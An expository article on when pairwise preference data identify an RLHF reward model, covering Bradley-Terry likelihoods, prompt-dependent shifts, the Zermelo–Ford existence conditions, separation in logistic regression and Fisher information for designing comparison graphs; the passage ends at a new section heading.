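# When pairwise comparisons identify a reward model: overlap, Fisher information and reliability under shift

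## What a reward model can learn from comparisons

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers fit it to records of which of two responses a person (or another AI system) preferred, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its statistical weakness is that a finite set of comparisons has to support scores for responses that nobody compared. The comparisons are sometimes sufficient, but sometimes several reward functions fit them equally well and differ on the responses that matter later.

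*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline in three stages. Developers first train a pretrained model to imitate answers written by people. They then fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, and finally adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The middle stage exists because comparing answers is easier than writing them. When the goal is a good tone or a creative story, there is no single correct answer to imitate, but most people can still say which of two attempts they prefer.

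Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of several language models. A participant asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which has the right name but is also longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these qualities the participant liked.

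### How developers collect the pairs

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, describes how such records are made in practice. Annotators see two responses side by side and mark a scale, for instance five points running from "A much better" to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. For training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Because the label is relative, it marks one response as chosen even when both are wrong. In mathematics, developers can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, without an annotator.

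Developers also choose which responses to compare. They prefer responses from the model in training or closely related models, and they may filter them first. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model of images and text, describes sampling responses from the developers' own best models and screening them by edit distance, similarity of meaning and length before choosing which ones to show annotators. Such choices determine which differences between responses the labels can provide information about, and outsiders can rarely inspect how they were made. According to Lambert, no open model had been released by 2026 with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it.

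The labels are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

### From judgements to scores

Because people are inconsistent, the usual approach is to model the probability of a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, assumes that this probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Then

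P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The 68% figure gives some feel for the scale. If every pair in that exercise had the same underlying probability p, and the two sessions were independent draws, the expected agreement would be p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. That corresponds to a score difference of log 4, or about 1.4. (Real pairs differ from one another and people remember their answers, so this is only an illustration.)

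Now take n judged pairs, with yᵢ⁺ the chosen response and yᵢ⁻ the rejected one. The log-likelihood of a reward function r is

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)),

and fitting means searching for the r that makes this sum as large as possible. In practice r is often a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with a single numerical output. In the simplest version they keep the network's internal summary of the prompt and response, a list of features that runs to 4,096 numbers for the model LLaMA 7B, and learn one weight per feature. As Liu and colleagues point out, the problem is then logistic regression on feature differences, meaning the features of one response minus those of the response it met.

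Developers can use the reward model's scores to choose among several sampled responses to a prompt, keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), or they can train the language model on the scores. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the language model moves away from a reference version of itself. Without the penalty, training would push the language model towards responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. The best policy for this objective (the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses) has a closed form: the reference probability of each response is multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/τ), and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

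### The shift that the likelihood ignores

In the log-likelihood, r appears only in differences between two responses to the same prompt. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Every term of the sum is unchanged, so r and r′ fit any dataset equally well, whatever its size. For example, adding 100 to every score for prompts about cookery would not change the fit to any comparison within a prompt.

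Adding a shift c(x) that depends only on the prompt does not affect the ranking of answers to that prompt, because every answer's reward changes by the same amount. Best-of-n sampling therefore picks the same answer. The optimal policy does not change either, because the factor exp(c(x)/τ) multiplies the weight of every response to x equally and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, depends on this cancellation. The reward implied by a policy contains a normalising term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the shift can matter in training code that standardises rewards before each update. If c(x) varies a lot between the prompts in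 a batch, it increases the overall spread of rewards, and dividing by that spread shrinks the differences within each prompt.

The main problem is comparing scores across prompts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that pairs poems only with poems and code only with code. A model fitted to this dataset will score both a poem and a program, but no label supports ranking one above the other.

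Developers make such comparisons when, for instance, they keep the highest-scoring responses from a large pool as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how the shift affects this selection. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the top 30% by score. Then they subtracted from each score the average that the same reward model gave to separate reference responses to that prompt. This pure prompt shift left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the selected responses got worse for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The original scores had selected responses averaging 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection.

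Surprisingly, the original scores worked fairly well across prompts, even for models trained only on pairs. The likelihood does not constrain how scores compare across prompts, so the useful information about prompts must have come from the network and its earlier training. Another model could lack this information, and its accuracy on pairs would not reveal the problem. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models on ratings, with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without the term ordered pairs slightly better (76.1% against 75.3% correct) but selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points lower. Ordinary preference pairs cannot determine c(x), but ratings or comparisons between responses to different prompts can.

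### Identifiability and three ways to fail

The shift c(x) is the mildest case of a general problem, which is that different rewards can produce the same preference probabilities on the compared pairs. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) define the scores of a fixed list of items as identifiable if the probabilities on the compared pairs determine them uniquely, once a constraint such as "the scores sum to zero" has removed the common shift. Similarly, a reward is identifiable if the preference probabilities on the compared pairs determine it uniquely up to a shift c(x).

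Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, even unlimited labels on one pair of responses identify only the difference between their scores. The labels give the exact preference probability, and inverting σ converts it to the score difference, so a probability of 80% gives a difference of 1.39. Anything further, such as the score of a response outside the data, has to follow from these differences and the assumed form of r. Nothing follows about a new response if every response has its own free score, but a great deal may follow if the score is a weighted sum of features and the pairs determine the weights.

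The first kind of failure occurs when the comparisons do not connect all the responses. The scores then have no unique solution, even with infinite data. Suppose responses A, B, C and D to one prompt each have a freely adjustable score, and annotators compare only A with B and C with D. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B changes none of the observed probabilities. Solving this requires labels that compare across the two pairs, such as A with C, rather than more labels on the same pairs.

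An estimated score difference can also be infinite when the true difference is finite. If A wins every comparison, raising its score always raises the likelihood, so no finite score maximises it. This can happen by chance. When people prefer A to B with probability 0.8, ten independent labels will all favour A about 11% of the time. Many preference datasets have just one label per pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that fitting such labels without any restraint could in theory push the score gaps towards infinity. They think the gaps stay finite in practice because neural networks are smooth and tend to give similar responses similar scores.

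The third failure is an estimate that exists and is unique but is too imprecise to use. If six of ten votes favour A, the estimated score difference is about 0.4, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.7, so the true preference for A could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 84%. More labels on the pair would narrow this range. When rewards depend on features, though, the data usually determine some weights more precisely than others. A dataset may determine the weight on length closely but leave the weight on accuracy almost undetermined. Fisher information measures how precisely the data determine the weights in each direction.

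A fitted reward model doesn't show which failure it suffers from. Developers often add a penalty on large weights or scores, and a suitable penalty yields a single finite answer in all three situations. Where the data identify nothing, that answer reflects the penalty. For example, if two equally scaled features always move together, a standard squared penalty gives them equal weight, regardless of what people cared about.

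### Why the pairs need overlap

Suppose that in every pair of a dataset the longer answer is also the more accurate one, and that the differences in length and accuracy are equal on some suitable scale. People mostly choose the longer, more accurate answer. A reward function based only on accuracy fits these choices as well as one based only on length, or any mixture with the same total weight, because all of them assign identical probabilities to every label. They give different rewards to a long answer that is wrong, which the dataset does not contain but a language model may well produce during training. The dataset lacks overlap, which means that the relevant features do not vary separately enough within the compared pairs to distinguish their effects.

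*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preference models that favour length, structured formatting and jargon even where these add nothing. It suggests one possible cause is that these features were correlated with preferred responses in the training data.

The same difficulty appears in real data. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and collected 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising lawyers. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer about 67% of the time, but quality and length were strongly correlated in these answers. If the better answer is the longer one in every comparison, a model with one yes-or-no feature for "higher quality" and one for "longer" cannot separate their effects. If there are exceptions, it can in principle, but only by relying on those exceptions,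 so when they are rare the third failure replaces the first.

Yang and colleagues then made new pairs by regenerating the lower-quality answers to be longer than the better ones. Returning lawyers judged 300 matched comparisons. If being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the original preference above chance. This may not be a bias, since a thorough legal answer may need the extra words.

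Length is easier to separate from correctness in mathematics, because a correct solution can be long or short. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses this to test existing reward models on school mathematics questions. A language model rewrote correct answers in a verbose form, averaging 477 words, so that length varied while correctness stayed fixed. The test allows length to affect a reward model's scores, as long as verbosity alone does not lead it to score an incorrect answer above a correct one.

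## When scores for fixed items exist and are unique, 1929 to 1984

The earliest work on pairwise comparison gave each item in a fixed list its own free score rᵢ, without using features such as length and accuracy. The probability that item i beats item j was σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, applied this model to chess. According to the paper's English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), players in tournaments of the time all met each other equally often, and organisers ranked them by games won. Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, explains that Zermelo wanted ratings for tournaments without this balance, where some players face harder opponents than others.

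David and Edwards (2001) report in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that statisticians overlooked Zermelo's 1929 paper until the mid-1960s. By then Bradley and Terry had rediscovered its model, and L. R. Ford's *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (1957) had given the condition under which the model's scores have a finite best fit.

### Connected comparison graphs

Suppose the four responses A, B, C and D are again compared only as A–B and C–D. A wins eight of its ten comparisons with B, and C wins six of its ten with D. The best-fitting score differences are log(8/2) = 1.39 for A over B and log(6/4) = 0.41 for C over D, but these comparisons don't determine the difference between A and C.

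The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that someone compared. Here it has two separate pieces, A–B and C–D. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that no amount of data can rank two items from different pieces. Many papers use strengths, exp(rᵢ), instead of scores. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) observes that doubling every strength in one piece leaves the likelihood unchanged.

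Comparing one item from each piece is enough to put all the scores on one scale. If people prefer B to C with probability 0.3, then B's score is 0.85 below C's. If the other two differences are also exact, A's score is 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 above C's, which implies that people prefer A to C with probability 0.63, although nobody compared them. A graph is connected if a path of edges joins every two items. Adding the score differences along a path gives the difference between its ends, so in a connected graph the preference probabilities determine all the scores up to a common shift. Connecting n items takes at least n − 1 compared pairs.

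This inference relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores reproduces them, and a sum along a path can be badly wrong.

### The Zermelo–Ford condition

A connected graph identifies the scores when the preference probabilities are known exactly, but a finite number of votes may still give no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons and B beats C in all ten of theirs. The graph A–B–C is connected. If B's score is 0, A's is t and C's is −t, the likelihood of the twenty votes is σ(t)²⁰. This is 0.002 at t = 1, 0.38 at t = 3, 0.87 at t = 5 and 0.999 at t = 10. It keeps rising towards 1 as t grows but never reaches it, so no finite t is best. The votes support the order A, B, C but don't determine the sizes of the gaps, or even which gap is larger, because the likelihood also approaches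 1 when both gaps grow with one always twice the other.

Ford's condition rules this out by requiring that, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from winner to loser for every result, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that the condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite estimate, whether one removes the common shift by making the scores sum to zero or by fixing one item's score at zero.

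The condition is necessary because without it the likelihood has no unique maximum. If two groups never met, shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged. If they met and one group won every time, raising all of that group's scores by the same amount makes every result between the groups more probable without affecting the comparisons within each group, so the likelihood can always be increased. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives this argument in terms of doubling strengths.

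For the other direction, suppose the condition holds, and let R be the distance between the highest and lowest of n scores. The n − 1 gaps between neighbouring scores add up to R, so at least one gap is R/(n − 1) or more. By the condition, some item below that gap beat some item above it, and the model gives that upset a log-probability of at most −R/(n − 1). The other votes contribute zero or less, so the whole log-likelihood is also at most −R/(n − 1). Equal scores give −m log 2 for m votes, so any scores that do at least as well have R ≤ (n − 1)m log 2. The log-likelihood is continuous, so it has a maximum on this bounded, closed region.

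There is only one maximum because log σ is strictly concave, meaning that its value halfway between two different points is higher than the average of its values at those points. Suppose two different sets of scores, each summing to zero, both maximized the likelihood. On a connected graph, the score difference for at least one compared pair would not be the same in both sets. The scores halfway between the two sets would then have a higher likelihood than either, which is a contradiction.

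In the A–B–C example, if C beats A once, the arrows form a loop and the best fit becomes finite. Both gaps are then 2.21, so A has a 90% chance of beating B and a 98.8% chance of beating C. At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. As a check, A's expected number is 10 × 0.901 + 0.988, or 10, which matches its actual wins.

The effect of an upset depends on which pair it occurs in. If C beats B once instead, A is still undefeated and its score still goes to infinity, while the gap between the scores of B and C is log 10, about 2.3. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a rule that covers all such cases. If chains of wins lead from i to j and from j to i, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain leads only from i to j, the fitted probability is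 1. If no chain leads either way, it can take any value.

The last case can arise even on a connected graph. Suppose A beats B and C every time and nobody compares B with C. If we knew the exact win probabilities against A, we could use them to work out the preference between B and C. But with these results, the best fit puts B and C infinitely far below A, and any preference between them fits equally well.

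More votes make these accidents rarer when the true scores are finite. On a connected graph, the condition holds if both items have won at least once in every compared pair. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that the probability of this is at least 1 − n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))ᴸ, where κ is the largest ratio between two items' strengths and L is the smallest number of votes on any compared pair. If there are four items and no preference is stronger than 80%, κ is at most 4, and the probability is at least 86% with twenty votes per pair and 98.5% with thirty. Repeated votes are not necessary, since single votes can also form loops.

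### Separation in logistic regression

The same failure occurs when the score is a weighted sum of features. Let w be the weights and δᵢ the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison i. The log-likelihood is Σᵢ log σ(w·δᵢ). If some w makes w·δᵢ positive for every comparison, scaling w up makes every label more probable, and the likelihood approaches 1 without reaching it. For example, if length is the only feature and the longer response won every comparison, the estimated weight on length is infinite.

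Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, worked out when logistic regression has a finite estimate. Statisticians call the situation just described complete separation. In quasi-complete separation, some w makes w·δᵢ zero for some comparisons and positive for all the others. Moving any weights in the direction w leaves the fit to the zero comparisons unchanged and improves the fit to the rest, so again no finite weights maximize the likelihood. If neither kind of separation occurs, which Albert and Anderson call "overlap", the estimate is finite. It is also unique if no non-zero w makes w·δᵢ zero for every comparison.

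Butler and Whelan apply this classification to the fixed-item model. Each item has its own yes-or-no feature, whose weight is the item's score. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the weights (1, 0, −1) separate the data completely. If C has also beaten B once, the separation is only quasi-complete, with weights (1, 0, 0).

Overlap in this sense depends on the labels, while overlap between features depends only on which pairs people compared. A dataset can have this kind of overlap without having overlap between features. For example, if differences in length and accuracy are always proportional, a few votes for the shorter, less accurate answer prevent separation but still leave the two weights unidentified.

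Separation is hard to avoid when there are many features and few comparisons. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, up to 4,096 feature differences can be linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). If they are, some w gives w·δᵢ = 1 for every comparison, whichever response won. Random labels would be just as separable, so a perfect fit to the training labels is weak evidence that the weights reflect what people value.

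Fitting software may not make it obvious when finite estimates don't exist. An iterative method can keep increasing the scores until it reaches its step limit, then return large but finite values. Butler and Whelan give this as the usual reason for reaching the limit, and recommend finding the infinite estimates first.

### What penalties and early stopping add

Developers often add penalties that make infinite estimates finite. Fang and colleagues give the example of a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero has the same effect on the most probable scores.

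For a single vote for A over B, the log-likelihood is log σ(s), where s is the difference between their scores. Without a penalty, it keeps increasing with s, so no finite s maximizes it. Subtracting a penalty of (λ/2)s² puts the maximum where σ(−s) = λs. For λ = 0.1, the solution is s = 1.6, which gives an 84% probability that A is preferred. For λ = 0.01 it is 3.4, or 97%, and for λ = 0.001 it is 5.2, or 99.5%. All three estimates use the same vote and differ only because of the developer's choice of λ.

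Early stopping, or ending training before the fit has converged, works in a similar way. Suppose training starts at s = 0 and raises s in many small steps, each equal to a fixed step size times the slope of log σ(s). If T is the step size times the number of steps, then s + exp(s) is approximately T + 1. Stopping at T = 10 gives s = 2.2, at 100 gives 4.6, and at 1,000 gives 6.9. The estimate grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so it stays moderate for a long time, but it reflects how long training lasted rather than how strongly people prefer A.

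Neither method supplies a missing connection. For the four items compared only as A–B and C–D, a very light squared penalty centres each pair on zero and gives scores of about 0.69 for A, −0.69 for B, 0.20 for C and −0.20 for D, so the ranking is A, C, D, B. The votes support only A above B and C above D, and the rest of the ranking comes from the penalty. Training from scores of zero centres the pairs in the same way, because each vote raises one score by as much as it lowers the other.

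A penalty may still improve predictions if extreme preferences are rare, but that is an assumption about people that needs evidence other than these votes.

### Why separate scores fail for language-model responses

The fixed-item model suits rankings of whole language models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing models. It collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average.

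In reward-model data, by contrast, the items are individual responses. Sun and colleagues describe a typical dataset as comparing each response with one other, once. N responses then yield N/2 comparisons, which form N/2 isolated edges in the comparison graph. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons, but connecting them all would take at least 99,999. If developers chose the pairs at random, they would need on the order of N log N comparisons to estimate the scores, or about 1.15 million here, ignoring constant factors. With far fewer, many responses would probably not be compared at all.

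Each prompt has only one edge with one label, so the Zermelo–Ford condition always fails within a prompt. The chosen response gets a score infinitely far above the rejected one, which adds no information beyond the label. This is a bigger problem than the missing edges between prompts, which allow a shift c(x) that does no harm when the aim is to rank answers to one prompt.

Collecting several labels per pair does not always make the estimated score gap finite. MultiPref, a dataset on which Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models, has 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct responses, about two per prompt, with four annotations for each comparison. If each annotator independently had an 80% chance of preferring one particular response in a pair, all four would agree on 41% of the pairs, and the estimated gaps for those pairs would be infinite.

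Even perfect estimates for these pairs would not give us a score for a new response from the language model. To score new responses, the reward model has to share parameters between responses through their features, so that votes on one pair also affect the scores of responses outside it.

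## How Fisher information measures precision

The precision of the feature weights estimated from votes depends on which differences the compared pairs contain and how predictable the votes were. Fisher information combines both factors in one matrix.

### The information in one comparison

Let δ be the feature difference between two responses, w the weights, and p = σ(w·δ) the probability that the first response wins. Set y = 1 if it wins and y = 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of this one vote is

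y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w simplifies to (y − p)δ. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)δδᵀ. Here δδᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the difference in feature j times the difference in feature k. The Fisher information is the expected curvature with its sign reversed:

I = p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

The outcome y no longer appears, so for a given p the information is the same whichever response wins. For independent comparisons, the matrices sum to I = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δᵢδᵢᵀ. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply this formula to reward models for language models in *Reviving The Classics*. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves, the smaller the change in the weights needed to make the votes much less probable. If it is nearly flat, very different weights explain the votes almost equally well.

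The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the vote. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so with the same δ it takes about 25 votes on a 99% pair to give as much information as one vote on an even pair. Shen and colleagues compare such lopsided pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. The champion would win almost every time whether the gap in skill was large or enormous, so the result hardly helps to measure the gap.

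The other factor, δδᵀ, depends only on the responses. Comparing two answers of equal length provides no information about the weight on length, however close the vote. Halving every feature difference cuts δδᵀ to a quarter.

### Large differences against close votes

A larger difference between two responses increases the information from a comparison, but it also tends to make the vote more predictable, which reduces the information. Take a single feature with weight w, and let u = wδ be the reward gap, where δ is the difference in that feature between the responses. If p is the probability that the first response is preferred, the information about w is δ²p(1 − p), which equals u²p(1 − p)/w². Since w is fixed, the most informative gap maximises u²p(1 − p).

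This quantity rises from 0.06 at u = 0.5 to 0.20 at u = 1, reaches its maximum of 0.44 at u ≈ 2.4, then falls to 0.17 at u = 5 and 0.02 at u = 8. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the condition for the maximum, 2/u = 2p − 1. At the maximum, p is about 0.92, so the most informative comparison is fairly one-sided. An even vote would require δ = 0, which means the responses would not differ in the feature.

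The peak is broad. Any gap between about 1.1 and 4.5, or a preference between 75% and 99%, gives at least half the maximum information. That helps, since choosing the best gap exactly would require knowing w in advance. (The calculation also assumes that labellers pay attention, since careless votes would matter most where the model expects almost none to go the other way.)

The best gap depends on the number of unknown parameters. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015), a survey of experimental design, covers logistic regression with a constant term as well as a weight. In comparisons, the constant could represent an advantage for the response shown first. The D-optimal design minimises the joint uncertainty about the parameters by maximising the determinant of the information matrix. According to the survey, this design uses gaps of 1.54 in each direction, which correspond to probabilities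 of 82% and 18%.

### Strong and weak directions

With several features, the data can determine some combinations of weights much better than others. To see how the information matrix describes this, start from the fact that the total slope of the log-likelihood is zero at the estimate ŵ. For a large sample, approximating the slope by a straight line near the true weights gives

ŵ − w ≈ I⁻¹ Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)δᵢ.

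Each term in the sum has mean zero and covariance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δᵢδᵢᵀ, so the sum has covariance I. Multiplying this covariance by I⁻¹ on the left and right gives I⁻¹ I I⁻¹ = I⁻¹, so the covariance of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of the information.

For the pair in which six of ten votes favoured A, the information about the score difference is 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4. The variance is the inverse of this, 0.42, so the standard error is 0.65. This gives the earlier 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.7.

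An eigenvector of the information matrix is a direction in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here each eigenvector is a combination of weights, and its eigenvalue is the information about that combination. The variance of the combination's estimate is one divided by the eigenvalue. The errors along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated.

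Consider 100 comparisons of answers that differ by one unit in both length and accuracy. In 90 of them the longer answer is also the more accurate one, so δ = (1, 1). In the other 10 the longer answer is less accurate, so δ = (1, −1). If all the votes are close to even, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and

I = ¼ [90 (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + 10 (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ].

The eigenvalues are 45 in the direction (1, 1) and 5 in the direction (1, −1). The standard error is 0.21 for the sum of the two weights, which determines the preference between a long accurate answer and a short inaccurate one, and 0.63 for their difference, which determines the preference between a long inaccurate answer and a short accurate one. The contrast between length and accuracy is a weak direction, a combination of features that varies little across the compared pairs and whose weight is therefore poorly estimated.

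If the 100 pairs were split 50–50, both eigenvalues would be 25 and both standard errors 0.28. If the longer answer were more accurate in all 100, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero, and more votes on such pairs would not separate the weights, however many were collected. The minimum eigenvalue therefore detects two of the three failures. The weights are unidentified when it is zero, and identified but imprecisely estimated when it is small but positive.

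The eigenvalues depend on the units of the features. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words multiplies the information about its weight by 10,000 without improving any prediction. Comparing minimum eigenvalues between datasets makes sense only if the datasets use the same features and scales.

The inverse-information formula also requires enough data in the weak directions. Spokoiny (2026), in *Convergence of alternating minimization and sup-norm accuracy bounds in perturbed optimization*, treats the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix as an effective sample size. General proof methods require it to be larger than the effective number of parameters, and confidence statements require it to be larger than that number squared. Spokoiny notes a much weaker condition for the individual scores in a Bradley-Terry model, where the effective sample size only has to be much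 larger than the logarithm of the number of items.

### The information matrix of a comparison graph

The fixed-item model gives each item its own yes-or-no feature. When item i meets item j, δ has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Suppose people compare them mᵢⱼ times, and i wins each time with probability pᵢⱼ. For any vector v of changes to the scores,

vᵀIv = Σ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

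where the sum runs over the compared pairs. Mathematicians call a matrix of this form a weighted graph Laplacian. Its entry for two different items is minus the weight of the edge between them, and each diagonal entry makes its row sum to zero. Here the weight of an edge is the number of votes times the variance of each vote.

Adding the same amount to every score makes every vᵢ − vⱼ zero, so this common shift has eigenvalue zero whatever the data. The informative eigenvalue is therefore the second smallest, λ₂. In the example with only A–B and C–D comparisons, raising A and B by the same amount also leaves every compared difference unchanged, so λ₂ is also zero. On a connected graph with finite scores, λ₂ is positive.

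The size of λ₂ depends on how well connected the graph is. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) attributes a low λ₂ to bottlenecks. If only a few votes compare items across two large groups, raising every score in one group by the same amount changes the score differences for only those votes, so the data provide little information about the gap between the groups.

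### Why accurate predictions can hide inaccurate scores

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyzed how the graph affects two kinds of error for d items with scores in a bounded range and n comparisons chosen in advance. Their L is the unweighted Laplacian divided by n, so each edge weight is the fraction of comparisons made between that pair.

The first error is the squared error in the estimated score difference, averaged over the comparisons in the data. It measures how well the model would predict new votes on the same pairs. Shah and colleagues proved that it scales as d/n for any connected graph. The second error is the total squared error of the d scores. Their upper bound on it is proportional to d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is now the second eigenvalue of L.

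The case where all votes are close to even shows why the errors behave so differently. The information matrix is then nL/4, so the variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ is 4/(nλᵢ). The average over compared pairs weights each variance by λᵢ, so each of the d − 1 directions with a nonzero eigenvalue contributes 4/n, for a total of 4(d − 1)/n. The total score error adds the variances without weights, which gives (4/n)Σ 1/λᵢ, leaving out the zero eigenvalue.

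An error in a weak direction can therefore be large but barely affect predictions on the compared pairs, because those pairs hardly vary in that direction. Testing on new votes about similar pairs will not reveal the error, which shows up only on pairs that differ more in that direction.

The eigenvalues of L add up to 2, because L is an average over comparisons and the diagonal entries for each comparison add up to 2. Since one eigenvalue is zero, λ₂ cannot exceed the average of the others, 2/(d − 1). The complete graph, in which every item is compared with every other, reaches this limit, which is 0.222 for ten items. On a path, where each item is compared only with its neighbours in some order, λ₂ is (2/(d − 1))(1 − cos(π/d)), which is 0.011 for ten items.

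The table compares four graphs. In a star, one central item is compared with all the others. A barbell is two complete graphs of equal size joined by a single edge. The rates, from Shah and colleagues, are for the lowest achievable worst-case error in the scores. The standard errors assume 1,000 near-even votes spread equally over the edges of a ten-item graph.

| Graph | Compared pairs, d = 10 | λ₂ of L, d = 10 | Rate for total squared score error | Typical standard error, compared pairs | Standard error, least precise pair |
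|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45 | 0.222 | d²/n | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Star | 9 | 0.111 | d²/n | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Barbell | 21 | 0.014 | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Path | 9 | 0.011 | between d³/n and d⁴/n | 0.19 | 0.57 |

All four designs would predict new votes on their own pairs equally well. But in the path design, the standard error for the difference between the two end items is three times that for neighbours, because nine separate errors add up.

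A graph does not need many edges to give precise estimates. The star uses only nine pairs. Shah and colleagues also show that expanders, which are sparse graphs without bottlenecks, achieve the d²/n rate with a fixed number of opponents per item. They recommend expanders over the complete graph when data are scarce, since the complete graph needs at least d(d − 1)/2 comparisons to cover each pair once.

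### Simulations and an experiment with paid workers

Shah and colleagues tested these predictions with simulated votes. They used the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution's cumulative curve. They drew the true scores in six ways, including some chosen to be hardest for a particular graph. The error, averaged over 40 trials per setting, was lowest for the complete and star graphs and highest for the path and barbell graphs. For the complete and star graphs, it scaled as d²/n even with the scores chosen to be hardest for them.

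They then ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which paid workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. In each experiment, they randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five graphs. They estimated the scores repeatedly, each time from the answers of five randomly chosen workers. The complete graph did best overall and the path worst.

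The experiment is useful because, as the researchers warn, real judgements may not follow the model, so real data can depart from their predictions. The tasks all had a true answer to check against, unlike preferences between chatbot responses, so the experiment is better evidence for the effect of graph shape than for the accuracy of any reward score.

The star's good result depends heavily on the model. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a weaker assumption, under which the items have a true order and the better of two items wins with a fixed probability, regardless of the gap between them. On a star, even unlimited votes then show only which items are better than the central one, not the order of two items that both beat it. The Bradley-Terry model would rank an item that wins 90% of votes against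 the centre above one that wins 70%, but under the weaker assumption both would win the same percentage.

### Precision for a particular pair

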